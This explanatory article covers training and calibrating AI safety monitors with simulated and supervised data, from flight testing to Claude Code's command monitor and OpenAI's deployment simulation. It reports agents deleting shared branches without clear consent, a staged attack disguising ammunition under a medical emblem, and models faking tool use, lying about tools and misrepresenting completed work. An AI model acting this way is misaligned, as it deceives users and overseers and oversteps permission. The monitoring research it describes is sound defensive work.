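# Simulated and supervised operating data for training and calibrating AI safety monitors before deployment

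## What a safety monitor needs to learn from data before release

A safety monitor observes a running AI system and outputs a risk score, or raises an alarm when harm is likely. Engineers use monitors on robots, cars and aircraft, and more recently on language models that write code and run commands. Some monitors are hand-written rules, but many are statistical, and their quality depends on the quality of the records they are built from, which must include behaviour that ended badly. Few such records exist before a system's release, so developers have to create them by running the system in a simulator or by letting it do real work while people watch.

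Flight testing is a simple example. A test pilot pushes an aircraft hard because the flight is meant to measure its handling, which engineers know only roughly. In a manoeuvre called the rudder doublet, the pilot applies the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. If the aircraft must not reach a sideways acceleration of 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity, a warning at the moment it does comes too late. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) designed a monitor to warn the pilot a quarter of a second earlier, which leaves time to abort, and tested it in simulation. The pilot here is human, but a monitor for an AI pilot would face the same difficulty. The current acceleration is not enough to predict a violation, since the same reading can come before a harmless swing in one aircraft and a violation in another. The monitor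 has to learn from past flights which recent readings tend to come a quarter of a second before a violation.

A coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands for a programmer, has no dial for a monitor to read. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the copies of the code on their own machine. The agent lists the branches on the shared server and issues a command to delete them. This example comes from the AI developer Anthropic's log of incidents with its agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic, describes the monitor meant to stop such commands. A second language model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and allows or blocks the next command before it runs. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the monitor wrongly allowed a command, it had identified the danger but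 misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would turn the monitor on by default for individual and team subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command planted among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

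### Systems, runs and alarms

The system is whatever the monitor watches, and the environment is everything the system interacts with. An aircraft's environment includes the air and the pilot, while an AI agent's includes the user, the files and the network. Harm usually involves both the system and its environment. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), a review of ways to test software-driven machines, gives the example of a rule that a car must not collide with pedestrians, which is as much about the pedestrians as about the car. A run is one recorded episode of the system operating in its environment, such as a flight, a drive, a conversation or an agent session. A run is harmful if it breaks the safety requirement at any point.

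*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as a function that takes the observations made so far and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. The score estimates the probability that the system will break its safety requirement within a fixed number of further steps, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes the alarm threshold. In the paper's example, an autonomous plane approaches a runway while vehicles cross it. The safety requirement concerns the true distance between the plane and the vehicles, but the monitor receives only noisy readings from camera-based sensors. Safe and dangerous positions can produce the same readings, so even the best possible monitor will sometimes be wrong.

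A monitor in this sense issues a warning, and a pilot, a backup controller, or a rule that blocks the command acts on it. Other safety devices act without warning first. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers flights of an F-16 test jet in September 2024 in which the pilot pulled hard on the stick and the safety software commanded a smaller load than the pilot had asked for.

A monitor can fail in two ways. It can stay silent on a harmful run, which is a miss, or raise an alarm on a harmless one, which is a false alarm. The miss rate is the share of harmful runs on which the monitor raises no timely alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs or actions on which it raises one. "Timely" matters for the pilot: Feldman and colleagues count a flight as a miss if no alert has come by a quarter of a second before the violation. Anthropic's published rates for its coding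 monitor, turned back into approximate counts, look like this:

| | Harmful actions (52) | Harmless actions (10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocks | about 43 | about 40 (false alarms) |
| Monitor allows | about 9 (misses) | about 9,960 |

The miss rate is 9 out of 52, or 17%, and the false-alarm rate is 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%. Each is a share of its own column. Shares calculated across a row would be misleading because the columns come from separate collections. Anthropic picked the 52 actions because they were harmful, and took the 10,000 from its employees' ordinary work. The share of blocked commands that are harmful in daily use depends on the prevalence, meaning how often harmful behaviour occurs. If one command in a thousand were harmful, for example, the monitor would block 83 harmful commands and about 400 harmless ones out of 100,000, so only about one block in six would be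 justified. If one in a hundred were harmful, about two blocks in three would be justified.

Overall accuracy can hide how often a classifier misses what it is meant to detect. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes an image classifier that looks for trucks in 600 pictures, 150 of which show one. It answers correctly on 458 pictures, or 76%, but misses 137 of the 150 trucks. A program that never answered "truck" would have scored 75%.

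Developers can usually reduce missed harms by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. A lower alarm threshold catches more harmful runs but also interrupts more harmless ones. Anthropic's monitor makes a similar trade by working in two passes. The first is quick and is instructed to block when in doubt. It missed 6.6% of harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second, slower pass reviewed only the blocked actions, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Which setting is better depends on the consequences of each error. After a false alarm, a coding agent has to retry once and usually finds another way, whereas a false alarm that aborts a landing is much more serious.

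### Why the data must exist before release

The monitor has to work from the first day of deployment. If its developers waited to learn from real failures, the first users would experience the failures the monitor is meant to prevent, such as a collision or a deleted production database.

Waiting for failures would also take a long time. Corso and colleagues note that a safety-critical machine's failures can be extremely rare by late-stage testing, and that real-world testing can be too dangerous during development. Software agents are less dangerous to test, but examples of their failures are similarly scarce. Anthropic had only 52 harmful actions because each one required the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and label it. With a sample that small, the miss rate is uncertain. The monitor missed 9 of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence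 interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

### Training, calibrating and testing

Developers need labelled runs to train, calibrate and test a monitor. In training, they fit the risk score so that harmful runs tend to score higher than harmless ones. In calibration, they use the scores of a set of labelled runs, called the calibration set, to choose the alarm threshold. In testing, they estimate the finished monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate.

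Using the same runs to train a monitor, set its alarm threshold and measure its miss rate can make the monitor look much better than it is. Developers may be especially tempted to do this when harmful runs are scarce. Suppose a developer has ten harmful flights from a simulator and a very simple monitor that stores them and scores any new flight by how closely it resembles the nearest stored one. Each stored flight matches itself perfectly and gets the highest possible score. The developer sets the alarm threshold just below that score and tests the monitor on the same ten flights, and it catches them all. The next harmful flight is similar to the stored ones but not identical to any, so it scores slightly below the threshold and sets off no alarm. The true miss rate is close to 100%, even though the developer measured it as zero.

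Ten new harmful flights for calibration would fix most of the problem. The monitor has not stored these flights, so their scores are typical of those it will give to other new harmful flights. The developer can set the threshold at the lowest of the ten scores. The miss rate on these ten is again zero, but only because the developer used their scores to choose the threshold. An eleventh harmful flight from the same source is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven, so it has a one in eleven chance of scoring below the other ten and being missed. The expected miss rate is therefore about 9%. To measure the actual rate, the developer needs more harmful flights that were not used in training or calibration.

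Developers can sometimes use the same data for more than one purpose without compromising the results. Feldman and colleagues use the same 50 unsafe simulated flights to build the score and to set the threshold, but they compare each flight only with the other 49 and test on 500 separate flights. Anthropic was less strict in one respect, because it tuned the first pass of its monitor on the same 52 harmful actions for which it reports the result. The 6.6% miss rate therefore probably makes that pass look better than it is.

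In a later, stricter test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set that the monitor had missed. Anthropic strengthened the monitor against them, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. This is good evidence of a real improvement, because Anthropic could not have tuned the monitor to the second set. It is weak evidence of the miss rate in ordinary use, as Anthropic warns, because the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

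### Black-box access

All three jobs need runs and labels, but none strictly requires access to the system's inner workings, which developers of monitors often lack. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. With black-box access, a developer can choose the inputs, collect the resulting run and repeat. Engineers can describe a white-box system in equations or a formal language, and can sometimes prove that no failure exists. Sampling a black box can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. If it finds none, confidence grows with the number of runs.

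One common reason a safety monitor can't use a neural network's internals is that the network was bought from another company. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) considers an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera and must stay within five metres of the centreline. The firm that assembles such an aircraft often buys the network that interprets the images, and receives neither its training data nor its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A business that rents a language model over the internet is in much the same position. Even full access may not help much, since large networks have too many parameters for current methods of proof. Methods that use a network's internal signals can be more accurate, but Sharifi and colleagues point out that they often need more memory and computing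 power than an onboard computer can spare.

A simulator can also be a black box, meaning that it returns runs of the system in a modelled environment when queried but does not expose its equations or internals. A large driving simulator with traffic, weather and rendered camera images is hard to analyse except by running it, even for its owners. The flight model of Feldman and colleagues can be written in one line, but their method does not use the equations and needs only the simulated flights.

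### Two sources of runs

A simulator can produce many harmful runs without hurting anyone. Feldman and colleagues drew an aircraft's uncertain properties at random from a known range, simulated a manoeuvre, and repeated this until they had 50 unsafe flights, keeping the safe ones as well. Labelling is easy because the simulator records everything that happens, and a program can check the record afterwards, even if the check is slow. For language models, the nearest equivalent is deployment simulation, in which a developer takes logged conversations and regenerates the responses with an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes its use on the models behind ChatGPT.

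The alternative to simulation is supervised operation, in which the system is put to real use while a person or a safeguard can step in before harm is done. This produces operating data, meaning records of the system working in its real setting, and can reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let its staff use a model that works alone for long periods, then paused access after seeing unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not captured. In some cases each step had looked acceptable and only the sequence was objectionable, so OpenAI built a monitor that checks the whole run instead of single actions, and tested it by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. Supervised operation is slower than simulation and yields few harmful runs when the system works well.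 A supervisor who steps in also cuts the run short, which can leave it unclear whether harm would have followed.

### Exchangeability and the simulation gap

The one in eleven chance in the example above depends on the new flight coming from the same source as the ten in the calibration set, a condition called exchangeability. Data points are exchangeable if their order carries no information, so that a new one is equally likely to take any rank among the old. If someone shuffled the new flight in with the ten old ones and removed the dates, nobody should be able to pick it out better than by guessing. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but successive moments of a single flight generally are not, because each follows from the one before. Feldman and colleagues therefore take only one observation from each unsafe flight when they set the threshold.

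A developer who calibrates a monitor on simulated runs assumes that they are exchangeable with real runs, which requires both to come from the same distribution. Feldman and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, treating the real aircraft as one more random draw from the range of aircraft in their simulator. If the real aircraft lies outside that range, or meets gusts that the simulator leaves out, harmful flights may score lower than they did in simulation. The chance of a miss would then no longer be one in eleven, and the developer could not work out the new chance from the ten calibration flights.

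The simulation gap is the difference between the distribution of runs in the simulator and the distribution in real operation. OpenAI distinguishes two causes in its own work. The simulated surroundings may be unfaithful, for example when a web search returns something different from what it returned in the original conversation. The inputs may also change, because people make different requests of a new model once they discover what it can do. A better simulator reduces the unfaithfulness but cannot by itself predict the new requests. More runs from the same simulator don't help with either cause, because they only make the estimate of the simulator's miss rate more precise, and the miss rate in operation may be different.

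## Generating labelled runs with a black-box simulator

To build a monitor from simulated runs, developers first decide what it should warn of, how early, and which measurements it will receive in operation. They then sample conditions, run the system in each, and label the results. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) applies this process to TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing that helps an aircraft taxi along a runway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using images of the runway ahead from a camera on the right wing, and a controller steers by that estimate. The monitor had to decide when the aircraft should stop relying on the network and hand control to a human.

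### Choosing the event, the warning time and the inputs

A program must be able to check for the event in a recorded run. Torfah and colleagues required the aircraft to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the run. They wrote this requirement in Metric Temporal Logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when.

Torfah and colleagues recommend basing the warning time on how long the backup plan takes to carry out, and they used five time steps for TaxiNet. A longer warning gives the human more time to respond but makes prediction harder, because more can happen between the alarm and the event.

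The monitor's inputs have to be available outside the simulator. A flight simulator stores the aircraft's exact position, but a real aircraft can only estimate it from its sensors. Torfah and colleagues also advise leaving out unreliable measurements. For TaxiNet, they suggest using the weather and the time of day, but probably not the camera images or the network's own estimate, because the monitor is needed in case those are wrong. Developers can also calculate new inputs from the reliable measurements, such as the recent change in the aircraft's heading.

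### Sampling conditions and running the system

Torfah and colleagues described the conditions in Scenic, a programming language for specifying random scenes. Their program, about a dozen lines long, draws a time between 6 am and 6 pm and makes it rain in a third of runs, always with one of three cloud types. It places the aircraft up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway, and points it up to 30 degrees off course. The flight simulator X-Plane then turns these settings into camera images, the network and controller steer the aircraft, and the software records the run.

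Sampling the weather and the starting position is much easier than sampling images directly, and it gives each failure a description an engineer can use, such as "clear sky, 2 pm". But any rate calculated from the runs applies only to the simulator's mix of conditions. If it rains a third of the time in the simulator and a tenth of the time at the airport, the simulated failure rate will be wrong for that airport even if every run is perfectly realistic.

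### Labelling with information the monitor won't have

Torfah and colleagues labelled each time step by what happened later in the run. They skipped the five steps of warning time and checked the ten steps after that. If the requirement held in at least eight of the ten, the label was "safe". The tolerance of two steps kept brief deviations from counting as failures. An observation at step 100, for example, gets its label from steps 106 to 115:

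| Information in the simulated run | Input to the monitor | Used for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and time of day | Yes | No |
| Skid marks on the runway, steps 91–100 | In the second of two monitors | No |
| Camera images and the network's estimate | No | No |
| True distance from the centreline, steps 106–115 | No | Yes |

If information from the last row leaks into the inputs, the monitor will do very well in the simulator and fail in operation, where that information is unavailable. The skid marks are a less obvious risk because X-Plane can provide their locations, but a real aircraft would need another source, such as a map of the runway.

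The inputs can be observations from a single moment or from a short recent window. Torfah and colleagues slide a window of fixed length along each run, so that the monitor doesn't depend too much on how the run began or on events that no longer matter, such as a small patch of skid marks that caused an error from which the aircraft soon recovered. Sliding the window turns 500 runs into many more labelled examples, but neighbouring windows overlap and share the same weather. Developers should therefore assign whole runs to training, calibration or testing, because shuffling the windows would put near-copies of the training examples in the test set.

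### The risk score as a probability

Two windows can contain the same observations but have different labels if one aircraft recovered and the other did not. Torfah and colleagues call such data ambiguous and describe two ways to resolve it. A developer can label every matching window as a violation if any of them led to one, or average their labels. Skurka and colleagues' formal definition of risk helps explain the difference between the two methods.

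They call the sequence of true states so far a path, written π, and the sequence of observations a trace, written τ. The specification φ is the set of paths that count as safe. For a horizon of h steps, the risk of a path is:

r(π) = probability that the run violates φ within the next h steps, given π

The monitor receives τ and not π, and many paths can produce the same trace. Skurka and colleagues define the ideal monitor as the one with the smallest expected error, and measure the error as the squared difference between the score and the true risk. That monitor's score is the average risk of all the paths that could have produced the trace, weighted by how likely each one is:

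M\*(τ) = Σ P(π | τ) · r(π), summed over all paths π

Suppose a set of readings comes from a safe position 80% of the time, where the risk is 0.01, and from a dangerous position 20% of the time, where the risk is 0.5. The ideal score is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108. This is too high for the safe position and much too low for the dangerous one, but no monitor with only these readings can do better on average.

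Developers with a black-box simulator cannot calculate this sum because they don't know the probabilities in it, but they can estimate the result from labelled runs. If 1,000 windows contain these readings, about 108 should precede a violation. If those windows are labelled 1 and the rest 0, the single score that minimises squared error is the average label, about 0.108. The contradictory labels are useful because the proportion of 1s estimates the risk. Labelling all 1,000 windows as violations would raise the score to 1.

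Some overestimation may be desirable. Skurka and colleagues call a monitor cautious if its score is never lower than the ideal one. They look for the cautious monitor closest to the ideal using an interval hidden Markov model, which gives a range of probabilities for each of the system's possible moves. Torfah and colleagues warn against too much caution, because people start to ignore a monitor that raises many alarms. Neither the score nor the labels reflect how bad the violation would be, although Skurka and colleagues note that the definition can include severity.

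Exact matches between windows are rare. Torfah and colleagues calculated that even a coarse description of one TaxiNet time step has 6,144 possible values, combining 16 times of day, 6 cloud types, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions, and the presence or absence of skid marks. With 500 runs, most combinations never occur, so the monitor has to estimate their risk from similar ones.

### Kinds of simulator

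X-Plane is a physics-based simulator that calculates how the aircraft moves and renders what the camera would record. Its physics and its images can be inaccurate in different ways. For example, a simulator may predict an aircraft's turning circle correctly but draw shadows too sharply, which matters a great deal if the system steers by camera.

For a language-model agent, developers can write a scripted tool environment, a program that answers the agent's commands in place of real software. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on simulated missions, including one in which an agent organises military medical evacuations. The agent chooses landing zones, requests clearance and manages casualty records. The environment tracks where each aircraft and record is, and which channels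 are open for sharing data.

One example takes four commands. The agent first requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, then plans a route across the front line. Next, it amends the cargo list so that the free-text description mentions ammunition while the cargo field looks unchanged. Finally, it sends the aircraft across the line. Each command is acceptable by itself, but together they amount to misuse of the medical emblem, so the label has to be based on the whole run.

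Kekatos and colleagues combined the results of hand-written rules for location, timing and the meaning of text. A substantial share of attacks succeeded against any one or two of these sets of rules, but all three together stopped every attack in their tests with no observed false alarms. In a further experiment, a planner that did not know the rules broke them in most missions without the monitor and in none with it. After the monitor refused a command, the planner still found a permitted way to finish the mission in four cases out of five. A statistical monitor could learn from runs in the same environment, labelled using these rules.

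Timing errors can go unnoticed in such an environment. One command may change several facts at once, for example by opening a channel and moving a record. Kekatos and colleagues found that logging these changes as successive steps distorts every time window in the rules. The same mistake would distort a warning time measured in steps. Their evaluation also found that the protection fails when the monitor's view of the tools is incomplete or when an attacker can forge the evidence the monitor relies on.

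A scripted tool can behave exactly like the real one. For example, a simulated deletion can remove a file just as a real deletion does. The people and documents around the tools are harder to reproduce. A script has to supply the user's requests and the files' contents, and an agent may respond differently to a few invented files than to a company's real archive. Developers can instead take a logged session, keep the original request, and have a language model imitate the tools' replies.

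A third approach uses a learned video model. Developers train a neural network on recordings of a robot to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. The robot's control software then acts on the predicted images as if they came from a camera. Nobody has to write equations for how a towel folds or a liquid pours, which is a major advantage over a physics engine.

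Runs from video models are harder to label because the models produce images without a record of the true state. A person or another program has to judge from the video whether, for example, the robot dropped the cup, and may judge wrongly. The training recordings may also contain few failures, which gives the model little chance to learn what they look like. Comparisons with real trials should therefore cover failures as well as successes. A video model could correctly predict which of two robots is more reliable and still get both failure rates wrong. That might be good enough for choosing a robot, but it would be a problem for a monitor whose score is supposed to be a probability.

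### Expected conditions and the search for failures

Developers can sample the conditions they expect in operation, or search for conditions in which the system fails. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*, call the first approach validation and the second falsification. Validation usually aims to estimate the failure rate, and needs samples from the full range of expected conditions. Falsification looks for a sequence of events that leads to an accident, sometimes with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It finds failures faster, but the share of its runs that fail is not an estimate of the failure rate.

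A search works better if it can distinguish runs that were barely safe from runs that were safe by a wide margin. VerifAI, the software toolkit that Torfah and colleagues used, can calculate this margin for each run. An aircraft that settles into a path never more than 1 metre from the centreline has a margin of 1.5 metres against the 2.5-metre limit, and one that reaches 2.4 metres has a margin of 0.1 metres. Both runs are safe, but a search would try more conditions similar to the second.

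Developers can combine the two approaches with importance sampling, which means drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a system fails in 1 run in 10,000, and an earlier search has identified 2% of conditions that account for 90% of the failures. A developer wants 50 failures from which to build a monitor. Plain sampling needs about 500,000 runs. If the developer draws half the runs from the hazardous 2%, about 22,000 are enough:

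| | Hazardous 2% of conditions | Other 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per run | 1 in 222 | 1 in 98,000 |
| Plain sampling: runs | 10,000 | 490,000 |
| Plain sampling: expected failures | 45 | 5 |
| Half-and-half: runs | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Half-and-half: expected failures | about 50 | about 0.1 |
| Half-and-half: weight of each run | 0.04 | 1.96 |

A run's weight is its condition's share of operation divided by that condition's share of the sample. Hazardous conditions make up 2% of operation and 50% of the sample, so each hazardous run has a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and every other run has a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96.

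The weights matter for false alarms too. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm on 20% of harmless runs in the hazardous conditions and on 1% elsewhere. An unweighted count over the half-and-half sample gives a false-alarm rate of about 10.5%, while a weighted count gives about 1.4%, the rate users would experience. A developer who forgot the weights might reject a good monitor, or raise the alarm threshold and miss more failures.

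Weighting cannot make up for failures that never appeared in the sample. The half-and-half sample will most likely contain no failures from the other 98% of conditions, where a tenth of real failures occur, so the monitor is untested on that tenth. If it misses 5 of the 50 failures, its miss rate in the hazardous conditions is about 10%, but its overall miss rate could be from 9% to 19%, depending on how many of the unsimulated failures it misses. Those failures may also have different causes and warning signs. Collecting 50 of them by plain sampling would take about 4.9 million runs in the other conditions.

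The developer would find one of these failures about one time in ten. With a weight of 1.96, that failure would count as much as 49 failures from the hazardous conditions and would nearly double the estimated failure rate. Weng and colleagues point out that importance sampling still needs runs from obviously safe and normal conditions to keep the estimate unbiased. The 11,000 runs in ordinary conditions do that here, but they are too few to make the estimate stable.

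A sample without failures can still put a limit on the failure rate. If the chance of failure were at least ε, the probability of seeing N independent runs without one would be at most (1 − ε)^N. To keep that probability below a chosen value β, the developer needs:

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

With β at 5%, ruling out a failure rate of 1% or more takes 299 failure-free runs, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 or more takes about 30,000. The runs must come from the conditions the claim covers, so 30,000 failure-free runs in good weather don't bound the failure rate in fog.

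Weng and colleagues use this bound for a different purpose. They argue that neither a list of failures nor a failure rate shows which situations are likely to lead to failure. Their algorithm maps the starting situations from which the system almost always stays safe, and removes parts of the map when runs that start there go wrong. They demonstrated it on a mobile robot's collision-avoidance system. Such a map could show a developer where a monitor should raise alarms, but the method assumes that the tester can observe every relevant state, which a monitor in operation usually can't do.

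### Learning from the monitor's mistakes

For TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues collected their 500 runs in advance and used them to train two decision trees as monitors. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of simple questions about the inputs. The first monitor received the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. It raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, and the aircraft left the runway in most simulated runs under those conditions. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow was causing the network to make errors. The monitor raised far fewer alarms on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow.

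With this monitor in place, the aircraft still left the runway in many runs, often near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline. The monitor's inputs did not include skid marks, so training it on more runs of the same kind would not have helped. Torfah and colleagues trained a second monitor whose inputs also recorded skid marks over the last ten time steps. This monitor switched to the backup controller after ten steps on the marks. The backup controller brought the aircraft back to the centre, and the monitor returned control to the network once the skid marks ended.

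Torfah and colleagues describe the alarms and show a few example runs, but they don't give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate for either monitor. The case study is therefore better evidence that the method can find causes of failure than that it produces reliable monitors. The backup was also a simple program imitating a human, which would be more dependable than a person who has to take over at short notice.

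In the TaxiNet study, people noticed the first monitor's mistakes and decided what to change. Torfah and colleagues propose automating part of this process. A program starts with a candidate monitor and searches the simulator for counterexamples, which are runs where the monitor produces a miss or a false alarm. It adds these to the training data, produces a new monitor, and repeats the search until the monitor is accurate enough. A developer could also choose the general form of the monitor in advance, for example a comparison of the aircraft's speed and estimated position with a threshold, and let the program find the details.

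The program has to run the system both with and without the monitor. If the monitor raises an alarm and the backup takes over, the aircraft stays on the runway whether or not the alarm was necessary. Repeating the run without the monitor shows whether the aircraft would have left the runway. Being able to make this comparison is one of the main advantages of simulation, since nobody can repeat a real landing under identical conditions.

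Searching for particular mistakes is difficult because the learning program may require a run with a certain sequence of observations, while the developer controls only the simulator's input conditions. Torfah and colleagues note that running the simulator until the sequence appears is generally not feasible. The search is easier if the observations depend directly on something the developer can set, such as the weather at the start.

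Counterexamples also change the mix of the training data. A program that selects runs because they are informative may ignore how likely they are, which Torfah and colleagues identify as a problem for rare events. They add that such learning methods typically need less data but have weaker statistical guarantees. A developer who trains a monitor on counterexamples should therefore calibrate and test it on separate runs, drawn from the expected conditions or weighted to match them. Otherwise, the measured miss rate will mostly reflect how intensively the search targeted the monitor's errors.

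### Judging whether a simulator is credible

A simulator is credible for a particular use if its errors are too small to change the decisions that depend on it. For a monitor, those decisions are when to raise an alarm and whether the miss rate is acceptable. Checking the simulator requires real tests. Weng and colleagues note that developers occasionally supplement simulation with a limited number of trials on closed test grounds.

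There are rarely enough of these trials to check the failure rate directly. If the simulator predicts 1 failure in 10,000 runs, 300 real runs without a failure are compatible with that rate, but also with one 50 times higher. Developers have to compare quantities they can measure in every run instead, such as the aircraft's distance from the centreline, the errors in its sensors, or how close it comes to the limit. They can repeat the same conditions in the simulator and on the test ground, then calculate a statistical distance between the two sets of results.

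A comparison of simulated and real runs should include the monitor's inputs and scores. A simulator can predict an aircraft's path accurately and still produce sensor readings that are cleaner than real ones. A monitor trained on those readings might raise constant false alarms on a real aircraft, or miss a warning sign hidden in the noise. Developers can check for false alarms relatively easily by running the monitor on real, harmless runs. Checking for missed warnings requires real situations that come close to failure, which developers can sometimes stage safely, for example by testing a car at low speed or with a driver ready to take over.

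Developers also need to know how much the simulator's results vary when the conditions stay the same. Torfah and colleagues report that rounding and random variation in the simulator can make labels inconsistent even if the system under test is deterministic. Repeating each condition several times gives a baseline for this variation. If two simulated runs of the same condition differ by half a metre, a half-metre difference between a simulated run and a real one is not evidence of a bad simulator.

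The TaxiNet study shows how specific these checks need to be. The network learned from X-Plane images, and the researchers tested both it and its monitor in X-Plane. A real camera would produce different images, so the network might cope better with real shadows or fail in places where it did well in the simulator. To find out whether the network's errors grow in the same conditions as they did in X-Plane, the developers would need photographs from the wing camera on clear and cloudy afternoons, with accurate measurements of the aircraft's position. Measuring the aircraft's steering on a real runway would not be enough.

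## Forecasting a language model's behaviour from logged conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot can test its next model on logged conversations with the current one instead of inventing test conditions. In deployment simulation, developers replay those conversations with the new model before release and measure the share of its responses that show a particular kind of misbehaviour. This share is a forecast of the misbehaviour's prevalence. Before switching on a monitor, developers can use the forecast to estimate how many of its alarms will be true.

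OpenAI announced the method in June 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

### Replaying a conversation with a new model

Suppose a user asks GPT-5.2 for a recipe and then asks it to change the quantities from four people to seven. The developers delete everything after the second request and call the remaining conversation the prefix. The unreleased model, GPT-5.4, then writes the next response in an environment as close as possible to the real product. Williams and colleagues use 5.4 → 5.2 to mean GPT-5.4's responses to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. They draw the prefixes uniformly at random, so the sample has roughly the same mix of requests as ordinary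 use.

An automated audit then searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the developers aren't yet tracking. In the recipe example, the model might use its web browser tool to do the multiplication but act as though it had searched for the answer. This behaviour, called calculator hacking, first appeared in GPT-5.1.

The developers add any new kinds of misbehaviour to their list and write a grader for each one. A grader is a prompt for another language model to check whether a response shows the behaviour. They freeze the graders and use the share of responses that each one flags as the forecast. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates. If they changed a grader in between, they couldn't tell whether a difference came from the model or the grader.

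The method regenerates only one response per conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates. A monitor that checks whole runs would still need longer simulations.

### The test on the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly covered dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task, but also included reasoning in which the model recognises that it is being tested. The researchers used only conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and removed identifying information first. They excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments, so the measured rates may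 not hold for those uses.

Freezing the graders makes the comparison fair, but the rates can still be wrong. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless responses adds about 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the rate after release, which makes the two look closer than they are. Several of the 20 categories had measured rates around or below 10 per 100,000, so even a grader this accurate could distort them.

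Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first used "challenging prompts", real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already tested new models on these prompts, but chose them for their difficulty, so the failure rate on them is far higher than in ordinary use. To turn that rate into a forecast for GPT-5.4, the researchers fitted a line, on a logarithmic scale, relating three earlier models' results on the prompts to their rates after release. The second forecast was that each rate would equal the previous model's.

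### Where the forecasts were good

Deployment simulation was better than challenging prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and challenging prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, deployment simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and challenging prompts in 16.

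The 92% figure covers only large changes that actually happened, which a developer can't identify before release. For a developer, a more useful measure is how often large predicted changes go in the right direction. Based on the published rates for disallowed content, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. Even when the direction was right, the predicted size could be far off. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that unsafe responses about self-harm would fall from 7.3 to 1.3 per 100,000, but the actual rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0.

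Williams and colleagues also compared forecast and real rates directly for 20 categories in each of three releases. The correlation between the logarithms of the rates was 0.91, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with this error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

A correlation of 0.91 is less impressive than it sounds, because any forecast that reflects the large differences between categories will correlate well with the real rates. In every model, inventing facts is about a hundred times as common as some of the rarest behaviours. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

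### No overall gain over the previous model's rates

The main hypothesis, which the researchers registered in advance, was that deployment simulation would be more accurate than assuming no change. For GPT-5.4, the data did not support it. The simulation was better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
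|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
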